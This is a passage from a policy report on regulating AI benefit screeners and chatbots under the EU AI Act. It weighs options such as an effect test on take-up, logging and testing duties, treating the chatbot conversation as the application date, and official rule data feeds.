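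That looks affordable for a tool with thousands of users, but the authority pays it, not the users. If the authority also funds the benefit, it pays for every extra claim too. Withdrawing the screener would then save it both costs, and few people would complain, because they wouldn't know what the screener would have told them.

Compliance is also harder while technical standards are missing. Providers who follow the EU's harmonised standards are presumed to comply with the duties those standards cover. According to the European Parliament's research service, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and had published only one such standard, on quality management, by October 2026. The July 2026 amendments simplified the paperwork for small firms, but not for small councils.

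Recital 58 adds legal weight to the objection. It states that the Act should not hamper innovative approaches in public administration, provided that the systems do not entail a high risk. This supports leaving tool A alone, but it does not settle whether to cover tool B, because the dispute is about whether a screener entails a high risk.

A rough calculation shows when the objection succeeds. Take the illustrative screener with 30,000 entitled users, which wrongly turned away 8% of them. With personal help after a "yes", it still added 1,632 claims overall. Suppose the high-risk duties halved its error rate:

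- Wrong refusals would fall to 1,200, and 70% of those people would not claim, so 840 claims would be lost.
- The other 28,800 people would get a "yes", and 12% of them would claim because of it, which adds 3,456 claims.
- The net gain would be 2,616 claims.

If an authority withdrew the screener, its net gain would be zero. Across many similar authorities, the duties would raise total claims only if fewer than about 38% of the authorities withdrew the screener (1 − 1,632 ÷ 2,616).

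The result is different for a screener that offers no help after a "yes". With the smaller 5-point effect of a letter alone, the original screener reduced claims by 300 overall, so withdrawing it would be an improvement. The objection is therefore strongest for the best tools, because the duties would improve them least and withdrawing them would do the most harm.

Sharing tools would weaken the objection, because the main costs are per system. If 300 councils each built a screener, they could spend up to €12.1 million in total on compliance. Compliance for one shared screener would cost up to €40,400, plus the cost of each council's smaller duties as a deployer. But if the shared screener left out an exemption, it would mislead residents in all 300 areas.

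A council might also keep its chatbot but remove the personal verdicts, which would change it from tool B to tool A. This is probably more likely than full withdrawal. It would prevent some wrong refusals but would make the chatbot less helpful.

### An effect test

High-risk duties apply to certain kinds of use. They could instead depend on a tool's effects, so that a tool would be covered if it lowered benefit take-up among entitled people, whatever its output is called. This test is hypothetical, but it has two precedents. Under the draft guidelines, a job advertising system can be high-risk if it "meaningfully conditions access" to work, even without profiling. Article 7 requires the Commission to consider harm that falls disproportionately on a particular group.

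For each group g, let T₁ be the share of entitled people who claim when the tool is available, and T₀ the share who claim when it is not. The effect is

D(g) = T₁(g) − T₀(g).

The duties would apply if D(g) fell below a set limit, such as −1 percentage point, for any group. Groups could include people with disabilities, people who speak another language, and the lowest earners. The test should count falls and ignore unequal rises. The letters to Pennsylvania pensioners, for example, raised enrolment more among less needy people but left nobody worse off, so it would be strange to penalise an authority for that.

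An authority could measure D(g) with a randomised rollout:

1. Use tax and pension records to identify people who appear to be entitled.
2. Choose at random which of them, or which areas, get the tool first.
3. After some months, compare successful claims in each group between those who had the tool and those who did not.
4. If no group has lost out, give the tool to everyone else.

The main practical difficulty is the number of people this requires. The table assumes that take-up is 62% without the tool, as it is for Pension Credit, and that the authority wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level.

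| Fall in take-up | Entitled people needed with the tool, and again without it |
|---|---|
| 5 points | About 1,500 |
| 1.4 points, the average effect in the nudge units' trials | About 19,000 |
| 0.85 points, or a 5-point fall among the 17% who use the tool | About 51,000 |

These numbers apply to each group separately, and they rise if the authority randomises areas instead of individuals. A single town could rarely run the test, but a national agency or a large group of councils sharing a screener could.

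An authority could check a screener that everyone already has by linking its logs to tax, pension and claims records. It would look for people who were told "no", appeared to be entitled and never claimed. This counts wrong verdicts directly, but it cannot show who would have claimed without the screener. It also works only if users log in or identify themselves.

EU law partly allows the checks across groups. A new Article 4a lets providers and deployers use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect harmful bias even in systems outside the high-risk tier. But they may not pass the data to other parties, which is awkward when a tax office, a pension agency and a council each hold part of the record.

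Even a well-run test would miss some harm. If a tool leads to 100 successful claims in a group but causes 20 others to be lost, D(g) is positive and doesn't show the 20 losses. The sample also leaves out people whose entitlement doesn't appear in any record, such as someone with an undiagnosed disability. The method can't be used on Tool F, because no authority controls who uses it.

The authority would bear the cost, but if its tool works, it would also get evidence to help defend the tool against budget cuts. The best objection is that risk-tier regulation depends on classifying a system in advance, and under this test a provider could not know its duties until after launch. An authority that never measured would also never trigger the test. The test would therefore work better as a duty to monitor large official tools than as the rule that decides their tier. The results could go into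 the Commission's yearly review, which lacks this kind of evidence.

### Duties for every official advisory tool

Governments could instead require a few safeguards of every official advisory tool, whatever its tier. For benefits chatbots, Code for America recommends a route to a real person and a clear statement of what the chatbot can do. The four legal duties below are this report's own proposal, which builds on that advice and on the American right to apply for food benefits.

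**Tools could always offer the application.** Every answer, including "you probably do not qualify", would come with the form and a reminder that anyone can claim. For the €2,400 benefit, a 2.5% chance of success was enough to make applying worthwhile. The authority would have to process more claims that fail. If 100 people applied after a "no" and 10 succeeded, at two hours per claim staff would spend 180 hours on the 90 failed claims, and the 10 successful applicants would receive €24,000 a year in total.

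**A tool that tells people they don't qualify should give reasons and a way to reach a human.** The reasons should name the rule and its exceptions. A reply that people with more than £16,000 cannot usually get Housing Benefit "unless you receive the guarantee part of Pension Credit" would have shown the 71-year-old woman that she could claim. Code for America notes that qualifying for one programme often helps people qualify for others, so a good screener would ask early which benefits a person already receives.

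Referring people to a human adviser works only if the adviser can act on their case. In New York, Code for America tested live chat alongside Wanda, the virtual assistant for WIC. Local agencies run the programme, so the state's chat staff could not see applicants' records and often had to refer applicants elsewhere. The state decided to improve the chatbot and the website instead of pursuing live chat. A council that runs its own benefit would not have this problem, but a national portal such as America.gov might.

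One option is to **log the advice**. Deployers of high-risk systems must keep logs for at least six months, but that is too short when people find out much later that the advice was wrong, as Hansen did after 11 months. Longer storage creates a privacy risk, and some people will not enter their savings into a tool that stores their information. The authority could store the facts and the answer under a random code instead of a name, and give the user the code.

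**Separate testing for false negatives.** Suppose a screener is tested on 1,000 people, 100 of whom are entitled. If its only errors are wrongly turning away 20 of those 100, it is 98% accurate but fails one entitled person in five. Testing only entitled people reveals this. If a tool makes no errors on n such cases, its true error rate is below about 3 ÷ n with 95% confidence, so showing that the rate is under 2% takes at least 150 cases without an error. The cases also have to include every exemption, because a random sample may contain no pensioner with savings who receives Pension Credit.

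All four duties would apply to Tools B and C. Tool A gives no verdicts, so it would mainly have to offer the application and keep logs. Only the logging and testing duties could apply to Tool D, since it doesn't converse with anyone. The authority would pay, but much less than for full high-risk compliance.

The AI Act expressly lets member states keep stricter rules that protect workers from employers' AI, but it has no similar clause for benefit claimants. A national law aimed only at AI benefits advice could therefore face a challenge for conflicting with the Act. A law on all official benefits advice, including phone lines and ordinary calculators, would be less open to that challenge and would also cover software that falls outside the Act's definition of AI.

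In the Californian tax credit experiment, a denser notice cut claims by 6 percentage points. The most serious objection is that mandatory reasons, warnings and exceptions could make a screener's answers just as dense. Some developers would also avoid the duty on negative verdicts by telling everyone "you may qualify", which is true but of little use. Authorities should therefore test the wording on users before writing it into rules.

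### Counting the conversation as the application

A government could also compensate people for mistakes that safeguards don't prevent, by treating the date of their conversation with the tool as the date of their application. This already happens in the United States when a Social Security employee gives wrong advice, and often in Germany under the claim to restoration. The American rule would have to be extended to cover software, with three conditions: an official tool gave a wrong or misleading negative answer, the person was entitled at the time, and they have since applied.

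Limiting the remedy to wrong answers would stop people from opening a chatbot just to reserve an early date and deciding later whether to claim. The code from the log would prove what the tool had answered, which would avoid the dispute over memories that Hansen faced.

Someone entitled to €200 a month who discovered the error after 18 months would get €3,600 from the state. The remedy would cover tools B and C, and tool A where a general statement was misleading. It would not help people whom tool D passed over. A government could extend it to tool E, as Britain's 1987 regulations do for some outside advisers.

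Its weakness is that people can use it only after learning of the mistake. Logs could help if they included contact details for users who agreed to be contacted. Once the council found that its screener had ignored the Pension Credit exemption, it could search the logs for everyone with more than £16,000 who had received a "no" and write to them. An authority that saves money on unclaimed benefits has little reason to do this voluntarily, so the law would have to require it.

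### Private screeners and general-purpose assistants

The options so far do little about tool F, which may be the most used of the six. Under Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Commission's AI Office supervises both assistants that a company builds on its own model and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines, including the search summaries that many people now read first. But for a private question about benefits, the duties it can enforce are mostly the transparency duties.

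Consumer law would cover these tools poorly. The EU's ban on misleading commercial practices protects people's decisions about buying and using products, which don't include claiming a state benefit. A consumer authority could more easily act against a company for advertising its assistant as a reliable benefits adviser than for the advice itself. The EU's new product liability rules cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but they provide compensation only for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for a missed pension top-up.

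BSA wants usage policies to count for more in classification, and the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe wants clearer rules on when a deployer takes on the provider's duties. Both proposals concern businesses and authorities that use a general model, so neither would change the answer a pensioner gets at home. A company could change that answer itself by instructing its assistant to check for exemptions, link to the official form and remind users that they can always apply. This would cost little, and competitors could copy it, but no company would be obliged to keep the instructions in place.

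Governments could make the right answer easier to find by publishing their benefit rules as an official data feed. This proposal is the report's own, based on the test results. A feed of text would help only a little. In tests by Vals AI, web search improved the answers of models that could hold a conversation by only about 6 percentage points, and in tests by Simpson and colleagues, models missed exemptions even when given the full rules. A better feed would let the assistant send a person's facts to an official calculator and receive the result, along with any questions still to ask.

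The government would pay to build and update this calculator, and charities could use it for free. AI companies would have no duty to connect to it. Any error in the calculator would spread to every assistant connected to it, though officials could correct the error for everyone at once.

### Comparing the options

| Option | Origin | Tools covered | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
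| Change the guidelines | Partly CDT Europe, mostly constructed | B, and C and D if they check conditions | Providers and authorities | Not binding on courts |
| Add a use to Annex III | Power in Article 7, clause constructed | B, C and D | Providers and authorities | Authorities may withdraw good tools |
| Effect test | Constructed | A to D, if large enough | Authorities | Results come after launch |
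| Duties for official tools | Partly Code for America, mostly constructed | A to C, and partly D | Authorities | Longer answers may put people off |
| Conversation counts as application | US and German law, extension to software constructed | B and C, sometimes A and E | The benefits budget | People must find out |
| Policies and data feeds | Partly BSA, feeds constructed | E and F | Governments and AI companies | Voluntary |

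The order in which governments adopt these measures matters as much as which ones they choose. In many countries, ministers could impose duties on official tools by instruction before the Annex III rules take effect in December 2027. Those duties would also work in Britain, where the AI Act does not apply. They would produce the logs and error rates that the Commission lacks when it considers adding an entry to Annex III. If those records showed that official screeners rarely turn entitled people away, the case for high-risk duties would be weak. If they showed many cases like that of the woman with £18,000 in savings, the Commission would have the documented harm it needs under Article 7.
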